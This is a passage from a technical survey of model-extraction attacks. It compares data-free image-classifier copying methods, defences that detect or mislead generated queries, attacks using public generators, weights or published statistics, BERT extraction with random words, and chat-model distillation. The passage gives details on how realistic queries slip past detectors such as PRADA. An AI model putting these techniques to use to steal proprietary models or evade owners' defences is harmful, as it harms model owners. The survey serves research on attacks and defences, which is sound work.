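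The table compares these attacks on CIFAR-10. The victims have about 95.5% accuracy, except in the last row, where the victim has 93.85%.

| Attack | Labels | Queries | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | soft | 20 million | 88.1% |
| DFMS, soft-label variant | soft | 20 million | 91.2% |
| DisGUIDE | soft | 20 million | 94.0% |
| CaBaGE | soft | 20 million | 94.4% |
| DFMS-HL | hard | 8 million | 84.5% |
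| DisGUIDE | hard | 8 million | 87.9% |
| CaBaGE | hard | 8 million | 89.3% |
| DisGUIDE, rerun by Nguyen and colleagues | hard | 10 million | 81.8% |
| MetaDFME | hard | 10 million | 85.2% |
| CaBaGE | hard | 250,000 | 26.0% |

MetaDFME's figure is lower than CaBaGE's, but the two are not directly comparable. Nguyen and colleagues did not scale the victim's inputs to the generator's range, and DisGUIDE did about six points worse in their tests than in the original ones.

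Most of the progress since Truong and colleagues has been at large query budgets, where soft-label copies are now about one point below the victim. Newer work tries to avoid the long start-up period. *DiMEx* (2026) replaces the randomly initialized generator, whose first queries are pure noise, with one already trained on other images, and typically limits the budget to under 100,000 queries. Wang and Luan report that data-free extraction has also spread beyond image models.

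### What takes the place of data

These attacks use generated queries instead of data, but a small amount of data can greatly reduce the number of queries they need. When Kariyappa and colleagues gave their attacker 100 of the victim's training images, MAZE needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries, and the copies reached at least 97% of the victim's accuracy.

Needing millions of queries is a serious obstacle when the victim is an online service. Twenty million queries would cost $10,000 at Google's minimum price in 2016 and take more than two days at 100 queries per second. In their DisGUIDE paper, Rosenthal and colleagues called the earlier data-free attacks infeasible against services that charge per query. Their own attack needed fewer queries, but still millions.

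The assumption is more plausible for a model that runs on the attacker's own device, such as a phone or a camera. Truong and colleagues single out this case because extra queries do not raise the price. The owner also has no traffic to monitor. However, someone who holds the device may be able to read the model's parameters directly, and would then not need to copy the model through its answers. Data-free extraction is most useful when encryption or special hardware protects the parameters but the attacker can still run the model freely.

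Many of the best results also require soft labels. CaBaGE's CIFAR-10 copy was about one point less accurate than the victim with 20 million soft-label queries, and six points less accurate with 8 million hard-label queries. Because the budgets differ, the type of label accounts for only part of that gap. On CIFAR-100, where the budgets were equal, using hard labels lowered the copy's accuracy by more than eleven points. A phone app that shows only the name of a plant or a skin condition would give an attacker hard labels, even though queries are free.

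The attacker also has to know the input format. This is easy for a service that accepts ordinary image files, because pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the service does any further scaling. Nguyen and colleagues' concern about the range applies more to models that accept raw numbers. Most attacks also assume the attacker knows the number of classes. CaBaGE drops this assumption for hard labels and adds a class to the substitute whenever the victim returns a new label.

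Finally, the attacker needs training settings that work. Researchers normally find these by testing copies on real images. Rosenthal and colleagues used nearly the same settings for all of CaBaGE's victims, but warn that these settings may not suit other datasets. They also note that nearly all the tests use images and classes of similar size. A clinic's photographs would contain far more harmless moles than melanomas, and it is unclear how well these attacks would copy a model trained on such photographs.

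### Detecting and misleading generated queries

Generated queries are easier to notice than photographs because they look unlike a customer's images. In *FlowGuard*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested PRADA, the distance-based monitor that Pal and colleagues evaded with natural photographs, on 200 queries from MAZE and 200 from DisGUIDE. PRADA flagged 84% of the MAZE queries, 83% of the DisGUIDE queries and none of 200 real CIFAR-10 images.

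PRADA flagged nothing when the attack was spread over 100 accounts, but each account made only two queries, too few for any test of their distribution. In a full attack of 8 million queries, each account would make 80,000, so the result doesn't show that 100 accounts would be enough to hide it.

FlowGuard, Schwarzer and colleagues' own defence, checks each query separately. The owner trains a second model to estimate how likely an image is under the distribution of legitimate inputs, and blocks images that score below a threshold. FlowGuard blocked 96.5% of MAZE's queries and all of DisGUIDE's, regardless of the number of accounts, but it also blocked 17% of the real images. If one query in a hundred came from an attacker, it would block about 17 honest queries for every malicious one. Schwarzer and colleagues tested one victim and ran each test once.

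An owner can also answer suspicious queries falsely. Gurve and colleagues fine-tuned a large pre-trained image model on the victim's data and recorded where each class lay in its internal representation. Their defence, MisGUIDE, treats a query as suspicious if it lies far from every class. It answers suspicious queries at random with a set probability, which was 0.7 in the main tests. On CIFAR-10, MisGUIDE reduced the accuracy of Truong and colleagues' copy from 88.4% to 22.5%. It reduced the accuracy of DisGUIDE's copy from 94.2% to 24.3% with soft labels and from 87.5% to 27.3% with hard labels.

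MisGUIDE lowered accuracy for honest users from 95.5% to 91.8%, so they got nearly twice as many wrong answers. Kariyappa and Qureshi's adaptive misinformation reduced the copies' accuracy further in the same tests, but it lowered accuracy for honest users to 77.2%. MisGUIDE also needs a strong detector. When Gurve and colleagues used their detector as a classifier, it scored 98.1% on CIFAR-10, so an owner with such a model might prefer to sell access to it instead of the victim.

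Both defences work because current generators are not trained to make realistic images. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a generator to score well under the owner's density model, which would narrow the gap between real and generated queries, but they did not test such an attacker. A generator that already produces realistic images might also narrow the gap, although it would first have to be trained on real images.

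## Real data that data-free attacks still use

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion produce realistic pictures from text prompts. An attacker can query the skin-lesion classifier with these pictures without collecting any photographs, but the generator itself was trained on photographs its developers collected, some of which may show skin lesions. Zhao and colleagues define data-free attacks as those that work without access to any real training data. This definition leaves open whether using a generator that someone else trained on real pictures counts as access.

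Real data can enter a data-free attack through the generator, the copy's starting weights, published statistics and the images used to pick the best copy. To judge such an attack, a reader needs to know what real data went into it, how it got there and whether it covers the victim's domain.

### Pictures from a public generator

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, gave their attacker no samples, only soft labels and the names of the victim's classes. Against an image classifier, the attack has four steps:

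1. The attacker prompts a public generator for pictures of each class, such as a single cat in a realistic style. The attacker sends the pictures to the victim and discards any that the victim puts in a different class.
2. The attacker takes a picture from each class and adds more and more random noise until the victim changes its answer. The attacker keeps the noisy versions from before that point.
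3. The attacker averages the victim's soft labels for each class, then removes any picture whose soft label lies at an unusual distance from another class's average (more than three standard deviations from the mean distance).
4. The attacker trains the copy on the remaining pictures.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers generated 250 pictures per class, which took about ten hours, and made 6,000 noisy versions per class. With ten classes, that is at least 62,500 queries. For text classifiers, GPT-4 wrote the inputs. The table compares the copy's accuracy with the accuracy two other attackers achieve. One sends random pixels or words, and the other has the victim's training set and knows the victim's architecture.

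| Victim's task | Victim | Random inputs | Prompted generator | Training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2% | 60.7% | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 38.3% | 82.6% | 85.3% |
| Skin cancer (two classes) | 92.3% | 82.3% | 90.1% | 90.7% |
| BBC news topics | 95.5% | 74.8% | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| Film reviews (two classes) | 86.7% | 62.4% | 80.6% | 85.5% |

The prompted generator came within three points of the training set on CIFAR-10 and within one point on skin cancer. The gaps in agreement were larger. On CIFAR-10, the copy made with the generator agreed with the victim on 83.7% of test images, compared with 89.4% for the copy made with the training set. On skin cancer, the figures were 89.2% and 92.8%.

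The comparison may also favor the generator, because 85.3% is a low score for an attacker with the CIFAR-10 training set. In 2025 experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, a small network with random starting weights reached 90.45% after 45,000 queries with training images, using only hard labels.

Other figures from the same study weaken the skin-cancer result as evidence that a public generator can replace private medical photographs. The task had only two classes and used images of 32 by 32 pixels, and random noise alone gave a copy with 82.3% accuracy. When Ye and colleagues left out the noisy versions and trained only on the prompted pictures, accuracy was slightly lower, at 81.6%. The prompted pictures helped only in combination with the second step, in which the attacker explores the victim's decision boundary. It is therefore unclear how much information about melanoma the generator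 supplied.

### Whether the generator has seen the victim's domain

The attack assumes that the generator's training data covers the victim's data. Ye and colleagues argue that it very probably does if the two models have similar tasks. They point to DALL-E, an image generator trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. If the assumption holds, someone has already collected pictures from the victim's domain, and the attacker only has to find prompts that produce similar ones. The attack is then closer to querying the victim with same-task data from another source than to starting with an untrained generator.

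The third step only removes odd pictures, so it can't make up for a generator that never makes the kinds of picture found in the victim's domain. Ye and colleagues offer a proof that this filter always brings the generated pictures closer to the victim's data, as measured by KL divergence, but the proof omits a term for the removed pictures. If the victim's data contains anything like them, the divergence becomes infinite after filtering and the result fails.

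The generators might have trained on the researchers' five public datasets, so the researchers built a new one, PET, from frames of ten videos: three of dogs and three of birds from YouTube, and four of cats that they filmed themselves. The copy reached 86.1% accuracy and 88.3% agreement with the victim. The researchers left out the comparison with an attacker who has the training set, because PET was too small for that attack to work well. They also don't report the victim's accuracy, which the other two figures place only between 74.4% and 97.8%.

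PET tests whether the generator needs to have been trained on the victim's exact images, and the generator probably doesn't. But even a generator that wasn't trained on these cat images was trained on many others, so PET doesn't test a domain that is new to the generator. A harder test would use images that hardly anyone publishes, such as scans from a factory's inspection machine.

### What the copy learns before the first query

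A text-to-image prompt also labels the picture it produces. An attacker who asks for a frog gets a picture that almost certainly belongs in the class "frog", and can train a classifier on it without querying the victim. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a" and each class name, and trained a copy on the resulting images before querying the victim for hard labels.

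Before any queries, the copy already had 80.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If $A(q)$ is the copy's accuracy after $q$ queries, the victim's contribution is

$$A(q)-A(0).$$

After 5,000 queries, the copy's accuracy was 81.5%, so querying the victim had added about one point. After 200,000 queries, it was 87.9%, a total gain of about seven points, compared with about 93% for the victim. On CIFAR-100, the copy's accuracy rose from 45.5% to 60.5% after 150,000 queries, a gain of 15 points. The victim's answers seem to add more when there are many classes and the copy learns them less well from the generator's pictures.

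Shi and colleagues compare their 81.5% with 12.57% for DisGUIDE on the same 5,000 queries. DisGUIDE starts with an untrained generator and untrained copies, and nearly all of the 69-point difference existed before the first query. The comparison therefore shows little about how efficiently either attack learns from the victim.

The labelling-oracle argument is stronger where a public generator covers the domain, because the generator can provide both inputs and labels, and an attacker who wants only accuracy barely needs the victim. But the attacker must know what the classes mean to prompt the generator, so this would not work against a factory classifier that returns "type 4" and "type 7". Attacks that train a generator on disagreement don't need class names.

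### Searching a generator instead of prompting it

*DiMEx* uses Stable Diffusion without class prompts. The generator builds each picture from a code of $4\times64\times64$ numbers. The attacker searches for codes $z$ whose pictures leave the victim as undecided as possible:

$$z^*=\arg\max_z\ -\sum_{i=1}^{K}V_i(G(z))\log V_i(G(z)).$$

This quantity, the entropy, is 0 when the victim gives one class all the probability and largest when every class gets the same probability. For each promising code, the attacker also sends pictures from slightly altered codes, so the copy can learn how the victim's outputs change around that code. The generator stays fixed, so even the first queries look like real pictures.

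The table gives agreement with hard labels. The second column from the right shows Knockoff Nets, Orekondy and colleagues' attack, which queries the victim with real public photographs. The last column shows Truong and colleagues' attack, which starts with an untrained generator.

| Victim | Queries | *DiMEx* | Knockoff Nets | Truong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2,000 | 52.1% | 45.2% | 35.6% |
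| SVHN | 10,000 | 81.5% | 68.4% | 75.2% |
| SVHN | 100,000 | 92.4% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 20.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 45.0% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100,000 | 59.4% | 55.0% | 40.0% |

The pre-trained generator helped most at the start. After 100,000 queries, the untrained generator had overtaken it on house numbers but was still far behind on the harder CIFAR-100. This fits the idea that pre-training on real data saves queries the attacker would otherwise use on uninformative images.

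The exact figures warrant caution. The entropy of a hard label is always 0, so the search as defined has no signal to follow in that setting, and the hard-label results may come more from the generator's realistic pictures than from the search. *DiMEx* also reports a surprisingly high 85.2% agreement on CIFAR-10 for Truong and colleagues' attack after 100,000 hard-label queries. That attack was not designed for hard labels, and the newer CaBaGE reached only 26.03% accuracy with 250,000 hard-label queries in its own developers' tests. The *DiMEx* victims had started from ImageNet weights, which might explain part of the difference but probably not most of it.

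The stated reason for using a generator is that specialised fields such as medical and industrial imaging lack suitable public photographs. Yet the five test datasets contain house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects, which are all common in public pictures. The results don't show what happens when the generator's training data also lacks images from the specialised field.

Realistic queries are also harder to detect. PRADA, which flagged most queries from untrained generators in earlier tests, reduced the success rate of *DiMEx* on CIFAR-10 only from 84.9% to 61.2%. A second defence in the same paper reduced it to 21.6% by checking whether successive queries move steadily in one direction in the victim's internal features. An attacker who generated all the pictures in advance and sent them in random order would probably not produce this pattern.

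### Pre-trained weights as hidden data

Real data can also enter an attack through the copy's starting weights. Experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues can be used to compare the effects of starting weights and query images. They queried the victim with CIFAR-10 training images, photographs from CINIC-10 (another dataset with the same ten classes) and pictures from Stable Diffusion, using the same budgets for each. The victim in the table is a ResNet-34 with 93.61% accuracy, trained from random weights. One copy, a ResNet-18, started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and the other, a smaller network called SimpleNet, started from random weights.

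| Starting weights | Images sent | 1,000 queries | 10,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Victim's training images | 82.31% | 92.01% | 95.29% |
| ImageNet | CINIC-10 | 71.32% | 84.83% | 89.43% |
| ImageNet | Generated | 66.06% | 73.72% | 77.10% |
| Random | Victim's training images | 50.41% | 79.55% | 90.45% |
| Random | CINIC-10 | 41.28% | 71.02% | 84.44% |
| Random | Generated | 24.39% | 43.02% | 67.57% |

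Generated images were the weakest kind of query. With ImageNet weights, 45,000 of them produced a worse copy than 1,000 of the victim's training images. Real photographs from CINIC-10 also did better than generated images, by five points at 1,000 queries and twelve at 45,000.

With 1,000 generated pictures, the copy that started from ImageNet weights was almost 42 points more accurate than the one that started from random weights. The two networks also differ in design, so the weights can't explain the whole gap. But SimpleNet reached 90.45% when it had enough training images, so its design didn't limit its accuracy much. Most of the 66.06% therefore seems to come from the million labelled photographs used to train the ImageNet weights. Pre-trained weights helped less with real queries, where the gap was about 30 points, and less again with more queries, as the gap shrank to between five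 and ten points at 45,000.

Oliynyk and colleagues call the attack with generated pictures data-free, following the usual practice of classifying attacks by their queries. They conclude that data-free attacks don't need millions of queries, since theirs reached 78.51% accuracy with 10,000 when they selected the pictures by active learning. That result depends heavily on the pre-trained parts. CaBaGE, whose generators and copies start from random parameters, scored far lower with 25 times as many queries. The conclusion holds for attackers who can use a public generator and public weights that suit the task, but it doesn't follow for victims in fields where those tools are weak.

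The same study qualifies Zhang and colleagues' finding that a copy of a Caltech-256 classifier did far worse without pre-trained ImageNet weights. ImageNet overlapped with the victim's training data, so some of the benefit may have come from photographs that the victim had also trained on. Pre-trained weights without such an overlap might help less.

The victim's starting weights also matter. With 45,000 generated pictures, SimpleNet reached 67.57% against a victim trained from random weights, but only 50.99% against a more accurate victim pre-trained on ImageNet. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore advise attackers to train the copy the same way as the victim. This gives an attacker another reason to use public weights when the victim is pre-trained.

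### Knowledge in the prompts

Prompts can also carry information about the victim's data. Oliynyk and colleagues found that "airplane" produced nearly identical pictures of aircraft in flight, so they used "plane", which also produced parked ones. The prompt "bird photo" produced birds of the same size and colour, so they listed 31 kinds, from cassowary to nuthatch. They also listed faults for the generator to avoid, such as extra limbs and blurred backgrounds.

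Someone who had never seen CIFAR-10 could have made these changes to get more varied pictures. But the researchers acknowledge that subcategories can mislead the copy if the attacker doesn't know which ones the victim's data contains. For the lesion classifier, the attacker would have to know which types of melanoma the clinic sees, where on the body, and under what lighting. Most attackers could not guess even some of this, though a dermatologist could.

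The wording of the prompts may not matter much on easy domains. On CIFAR-10, the copy made with Ye and colleagues' short prompts reached 82.6%, and the one made with long prompts from an automatic prompt-writing tool reached 81.6%. Switching the image generator to Open-journey gave 81.8%. Any popular generator can draw a cat from almost any description, so these tests are weak evidence about subjects that generators draw badly.

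### Published statistics

For tables of records, an attacker can get a description of the victim's domain from published averages. TEMPEST, an attack by Tasumi and colleagues, generates each column from such figures. They tested it on four datasets (income, breast cancer, diabetes and irregular heartbeat) against an attack that starts from a few real training records, usually ten per class. With the fewest queries, TEMPEST's copies were less accurate by at most five points. With more queries, they were more accurate on the diabetes and heartbeat data.

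How much the statistics helped depended on the dataset. On the income and diabetes data, which have 14 and 9 columns, filling in random values on the victim's normalised scale worked about as well. An attacker who does this must know the victim's scale, which is information about the victim's data. On the heartbeat data, with 279 columns, the statistics made a large difference because random values almost never resembled a real patient's.

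In those tests, the means and variances came from part of the same dataset. For a more realistic test, Tasumi and colleagues searched the medical literature for figures that would help copy the diabetes classifier. They found means and variances for five of the eight input columns: glucose, blood pressure, insulin, body mass index and age. They filled the other three with random values between 0 and 1. Accuracy was about 15 points lower, and agreement about 30 points lower, than with statistics from the dataset.

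The published figures described only people with diabetes, so most of the generated records resembled diabetic patients and the copy learned little about anyone else. Tasumi and colleagues present it as a partial success that the copy recognised every diabetic patient in the test, but a copy that classified everyone as diabetic would do the same. They expect better results if figures for healthy people are also available, but did not test this.

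The victim was trained on records of Pima Indians, and the two medical papers that supplied these statistics studied the same population. The attacker relied on real measurements from that population without seeing any individual patient's record. Comparable statistics may not be published for a company's private customer data.

Statistics for single columns also fail when the relations between inputs carry most of the information. In a test on handwritten digits, Tasumi and colleagues generated each pixel from its own mean and variance, and the resulting images did not look like digits. After 37,500 queries, the copy had 35.40% accuracy, compared with 82.38% for the attack that started from real images. A few real records can partly make up for what the statistics lack. When real records made up about a tenth of the smallest query budgets, accuracy rose by about five points on the cancer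 and heartbeat data. With the largest budgets in that test (500 queries, or 1,900 for the heartbeat data), it rose by about one point at most.

Attacks that train a generator can't easily replace real data when the data is tabular. According to *TabKD* (2026), this is because the columns mix different types of value and because many victims are collections of decision trees, whose answers change in jumps and so provide no gradient to follow. TabExtractor, a 2025 attack, needs no gradient because it looks for records on which the victim's prediction is uncertain. According to *TabKD*, the records TabExtractor generates still tend to become too similar when there are many columns.

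### Judging a copy without real data

An attacker who has trained several copies has to decide which one to keep. Without real samples, the attacker can test them only on generated images, and the resulting scores can be badly wrong. Oliynyk and colleagues let their attackers set aside 5,000 of their own images as a test set, then compared the copies' accuracy on this set and on real CIFAR-10 test images. The results below are for the ResNet-18 copies of the same victim as before.

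| Attacker's images | Queries | Accuracy on the attacker's test images | Accuracy on real CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 1,000 | 94.58% | 66.06% |
| Generated | 45,000 | 95.08% | 77.10% |
| CINIC-10 | 1,000 | 64.30% | 71.32% |
| CINIC-10 | 45,000 | 71.02% | 89.43% |

An attacker who tested the copy on generated images would have thought it excellent after 1,000 queries. The next 44,000 queries improved the copy by eleven points but raised the attacker's score by only half a point. CINIC-10 photographs are harder to classify than CIFAR-10's, so an attacker who tested on them would have underestimated the copy, but the score rose noticeably as the copy improved.

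An attacker who uses its own test images to choose between copies can keep the one that is less accurate on real images. With the victim that had started from ImageNet weights, going from 5,000 to 20,000 generated pictures raised the copy's score on the attacker's test images from 96.92% to 97.58% but lowered its accuracy on real images from 71.97% to 69.01%.

The attacker in Ye and colleagues' work also tests the copy on some of the generated pictures, but only after discarding every picture that the victim didn't assign to the intended class. The test contains no pictures on which the victim and the prompt disagree, so the attacker can't tell from it whether the copy reproduces the victim's mistakes.

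With an untrained generator, the test images themselves keep changing. Let $S_t$ be the copy after $t$ rounds and $A_D(S_t)$ its accuracy on images from source $D$. The attacker wants the round

$$t^*=\arg\max_t A_{D_V}(S_t),$$

but has no images from $D_V$, the victim's own distribution. On the newest generated images, a low score may mean only that the generator has become better at causing disagreement. On older images, a high score may mean only that the copy remembers its training data. Neither score reveals how the copy would do on real photographs.

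This matters because the copy's accuracy can swing by more than 20 points during an attack, as it did for DisGUIDE in the tests of Nguyen and colleagues. Without real test images, the attacker can't identify the best round's copy and has to take the last one. More queries don't guarantee a better copy. On handwritten digits, the copy from Truong and colleagues' attack averaged 58.92% accuracy over the third quarter of the query budget but finished at 55.77%. MetaDFME reduces the swings but doesn't give the attacker a way to measure them.

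Choosing the training settings raises the same difficulty and also uses queries. To choose MetaDFME's number of generator steps, Nguyen and colleagues ran three full attacks of 10 million queries each and compared the copies on real test images. An attacker would have needed all 30 million queries to find the setting behind the reported result. Nguyen and colleagues also tried several combinations of learning rates at 2 million queries each. Their stated budget of 10 million queries covers only the final run, and Truong and colleagues likewise left tuning out of their budget of 20 million.

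Oliynyk and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using only the attacker's own test images to choose settings. Their 77.10% is therefore closer to what a real attacker could expect, despite the misleading intermediate scores. Measuring agreement on the 5,000 test images would still require up to 5,000 extra queries, which is small compared with a budget of 45,000 but five times a budget of 1,000.

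### Labels that would identify the real data

In their review of published attacks, Oliynyk and colleagues count an attack as requiring original data if it uses even a few original samples. Researchers could extend this rule to every way real data enters an attack, and report all the labels below that apply.

| Label | What the attack uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | Queries from a generator that starts with random parameters | Truong and colleagues |
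| Public generator | Queries from a generator that others trained on real data | Ye and colleagues |
| Public weights | A copy that starts from a network trained on real data | The ResNet copies of Oliynyk and colleagues |
| Published statistics | Figures that someone computed from real records | Tasumi and colleagues |
| Real-data selection | Real samples for choosing settings or the final copy | Nguyen and colleagues |

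For every label except the first, the paper would name the data and say whether it covers the victim's domain, comes from a related domain, or is mostly unrelated. If a generator's training data is unknown, the paper should say so. "Data-free" without qualification would then mean that the attack started with an untrained generator and a copy with random weights, and used no real samples or statistics in any decision before the final test.

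The labels would be more informative if papers also reported the copy's accuracy before any queries and the total number of queries, including those for tuning and for choosing a copy. Knowing the initial accuracy would make it possible to separate what public tools contribute from what the attacker takes from the victim. A control with random starting weights would also help, as SimpleNet did.

Under this scheme, the 77.10% result would be labeled "public generator" and "public weights", with a note that both cover CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. The same method used against the lesion classifier would get the same labels but a different note, because ImageNet weights are trained mostly on everyday photographs and the number of lesion images in the generator's training data may be unknown.

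## Language models and the supply of prompts

An attacker copying a text model can often just write the inputs, whereas one copying an image classifier has to find or generate suitable pictures. A general chat model answers whatever its users type, from recipe requests to questions about broken programs, so almost any sensible prompt (the text a user sends to such a model) is close to in-distribution and takes little effort to write.

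Realistic prompts are harder to produce for text models that do narrow private tasks. Suppose the skin clinic uses a model to sort referral letters by urgency. An attacker could write letters, or have a chat model write them, but would not know the clinic's abbreviations or how often doctors refer each condition. Some models that produce text don't take text as input. An attacker needs X-rays to query a model that writes radiology reports.

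### Copying text models with random words

*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can copy a text model without sending it any sensible sentences. The paper compared queries made of random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary with queries made of real Wikipedia text. Each victim was a fine-tuned version of BERT, a public language model trained to fill in missing words in a large body of text. To fine-tune BERT, a company adds a small output layer and continues training on labelled examples of one task. The attacker also started from public BERT and fine-tuned it on the victim's answers.

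The first victim classified sentences as positive or negative (SST2). The second labeled pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither (MNLI). The other two victims answered questions about a paragraph, either by picking out a phrase (SQuAD) or with yes or no (BoolQ).

Random words or Wikipedia text were not enough for the tasks with two-part inputs. For MNLI, the researchers made the second sentence by replacing three words of the first. For the question tasks, they drew words from the accompanying paragraph, put a question word in front and added a question mark. One question began "What are lists feature prominent", and the victim answered "must have", a phrase from the paragraph. The attacker therefore knew how the two parts of each input were related, even without samples of the victim's data.

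The table shows each copy's accuracy on real test inputs, with its agreement in brackets. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between two answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Queries | Cost at Google's prices | Victim | Random words | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% (92.8%) | 91.4% (94.9%) |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% (80.4%) | 77.8% (82.2%) |
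| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 (78.1) | 86.1 (86.6) |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% (72.5%) |
| BoolQ | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | – | 72.7% (84.7%) |

The copies did well on sentiment and worse on the harder tasks. On BoolQ, always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%, so the cheaper copy had learned very little.

When the victim returned hard labels (only its top class) for Wikipedia queries, accuracy fell by just 0.1 points on SST2, 0.7 on MNLI and 0.8 on BoolQ. Soft labels helped much more in the earlier tests with unrelated images, perhaps because those victims had more classes.

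More queries did not fully make up for the lack of real inputs. With ten times as many Wikipedia queries, about 3.9 million, the MNLI copy reached only 79.3%, while a model trained on a tenth of the real labelled pairs reached 81.9%.

### Why nonsense worked

The attacker's copy had already learned a great deal about language from BERT's pre-training before the first query. To measure how much this mattered, Krishna and colleagues repeated the SQuAD attack with QANet, which had no such pre-training. QANet scored 79.5 when trained on the victim's answers to real SQuAD questions, but only 58.9 with Wikipedia queries and 55.9 with random words. The BERT copy trained with Wikipedia queries scored only 4.5 points below its victim.

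Even QANet started with GloVe, a public set of numerical representations of words. Without GloVe, it scored 43.2 with random words. A copy that starts from BERT only has to learn the task from the victim's answers, while one that starts from nothing also has to learn the language, which is hard to do from random words.

The quality of the attacker's starting model mattered more than whether it matched the victim's. On MNLI, a copy that started from the larger version of BERT reached 76.3% against a victim built on the smaller version. The copy reached 72.5% when the two versions were swapped. On SQuAD, a copy that started from XLNet, a stronger language model than BERT, scored 89.2, compared with 86.1 for one that started from BERT.

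Some of the nonsense queries were also informative about the task. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD models that differed only in their random starting points and compared their answers. The overlap score was 90.4 on real test questions, 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random words. An answer that all five models gave probably came from something they had all learned from SQuAD, while differences between their answers were partly due to chance in training. Copies trained on the queries with the most overlap were consistently better than copies trained on the same number of randomly chosen queries.

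People could not detect most of this signal. Three annotators answered nonsense questions on which all five models had agreed, and their answers exactly matched the models' only 22% to 23% of the time. On real questions, they matched the correct answer 77% of the time. The annotators said they had looked for phrases near words that also appeared in the question, which explains part of the models' behavior but not most of their answers.

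Random-word queries also work much less well if the victim can mark questions as unanswerable. In another test, the victim was trained on a version of SQuAD in which a third of the questions had no answer, and it marked 97.2% of the random-word queries as unanswerable. On questions that had an answer, the resulting copy scored 26.6, compared with 82.1 for the victim.

### What real sentence pairs add

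Shafran and colleagues copied an MNLI model using random samples of the model's training data. The victim, built on the smaller version of BERT, had an accuracy of 83.64%. The copy reached 77.85% with 10% of the training set, or about 39,000 sentence pairs, and 81.94% with 50%.

When Krishna and colleagues used the smaller BERT for both victim and copy, 392,702 Wikipedia queries gave 75.7%. A tenth as many real pairs gave a slightly better result, although the two studies may have used different training methods.

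With 10% of the data, the MNLI copy was under six points behind its victim, while the CIFAR-10 copy in the same study was 16 points behind. This difference may come from the datasets rather than from text models being easier to copy. MNLI has only three classes, and its training set is nearly eight times as large as CIFAR-10's.

Shafran and colleagues also tried queries made of real words in random order, and queries made of fake words built from random letters. The random-letter queries did much worse. This fits the pre-training explanation, since pre-training teaches a language model how words are used but little about strings that are not words.

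A model's owner can filter out nonsense queries fairly easily. Krishna and colleagues trained a detector that distinguished real SQuAD inputs from random-word queries with 99.9% accuracy. But they point out that such a detector is only useful when attackers cannot easily collect real queries. Attackers can easily collect them for a general chat model, because their prompts look like anyone else's.

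### When the label is a written answer

A classifier picks its answer from a short list. A chat model writes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the victim answers prompt $x$ with the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the attacker trains the substitute to predict each token from the prompt and the tokens before it, by minimising

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log S_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

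A 500-token answer gives the substitute model 500 tokens to predict. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the answer can carry at most $500\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 8,300 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a hard label with ten classes. Real text is predictable, so it carries far less than the maximum, but still much more than a class label.

This changes the implications of the labelling-oracle argument, according to which a victim saves an attacker only the cost of labels. The QANet tests support the argument for short answers. When trained on real SQuAD questions, QANet scored 79.6 with the true answers and 79.5 with the victim's, so an attacker who already had the true answers gained nothing by querying the victim.

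SQuAD comes with true answers, but if the prompt is a request to repair a faulty program, the true label is a working program, which a skilled person might need hours to write. A chat model is still literally a labelling oracle, because it only labels inputs that the attacker already has. But when prompts are nearly free and good answers are expensive, labelling accounts for almost the whole cost of the data.

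Some sources of answers are cheaper. Public models will answer prompts for free, and automatic tests can check whether a program works. However, a weaker model's answers are of limited use to a company trying to catch up with a stronger model, and tests only help once there is a program to check.

### Choosing prompts for a chat model

The number of prompts an attacker needs depends on how much of the victim's ability they want to copy. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes copying one skill, such as mathematics, from copying a model's general ability to follow instructions. Copying general ability requires prompts from many subjects and usually a much larger budget. An attacker who wants one valuable skill can use the whole budget on it.

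Extra answers also help an attacker less if they resemble each other. A chat model chooses its words partly at random, so it normally gives different answers to the same prompt. Diao and colleagues propose that the owner reuse the same random choices when different accounts send similar prompts. Someone with one account notices nothing, but an attacker who combines answers from $K$ accounts gets many near-repeats.

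In the simplest version, which has no prompts, all $K$ accounts receive the same $T$ outputs. The bound on the gap between the copy's average loss on its training data and on new data then shrinks like

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\quad\text{instead of}\quad\frac{1}{\sqrt{KT}}.$$

For 50 accounts, that makes the bound about seven times larger. With prompts, the effect depends on how many different kinds of prompt the task allows. Diao and colleagues tested the method with a teacher of 397 billion parameters and students of 7 to 8 billion, and the students did worse at mathematics and programming. The number of answers an attacker collects is therefore a poor measure of how much the copy can learn.

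A student model may improve at things the prompts hardly mention. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes internal research in which copying a leading model helped the student acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected answers contained little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning ability, which the student picks up and can then use elsewhere. This is plausible, since the student is normally a large language model that already knows something about biology and computer security. Anthropic does not say how large the effect was, so the finding doesn't show how far a narrow set of prompts can replace a broad one.

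### Reported copying of chat models

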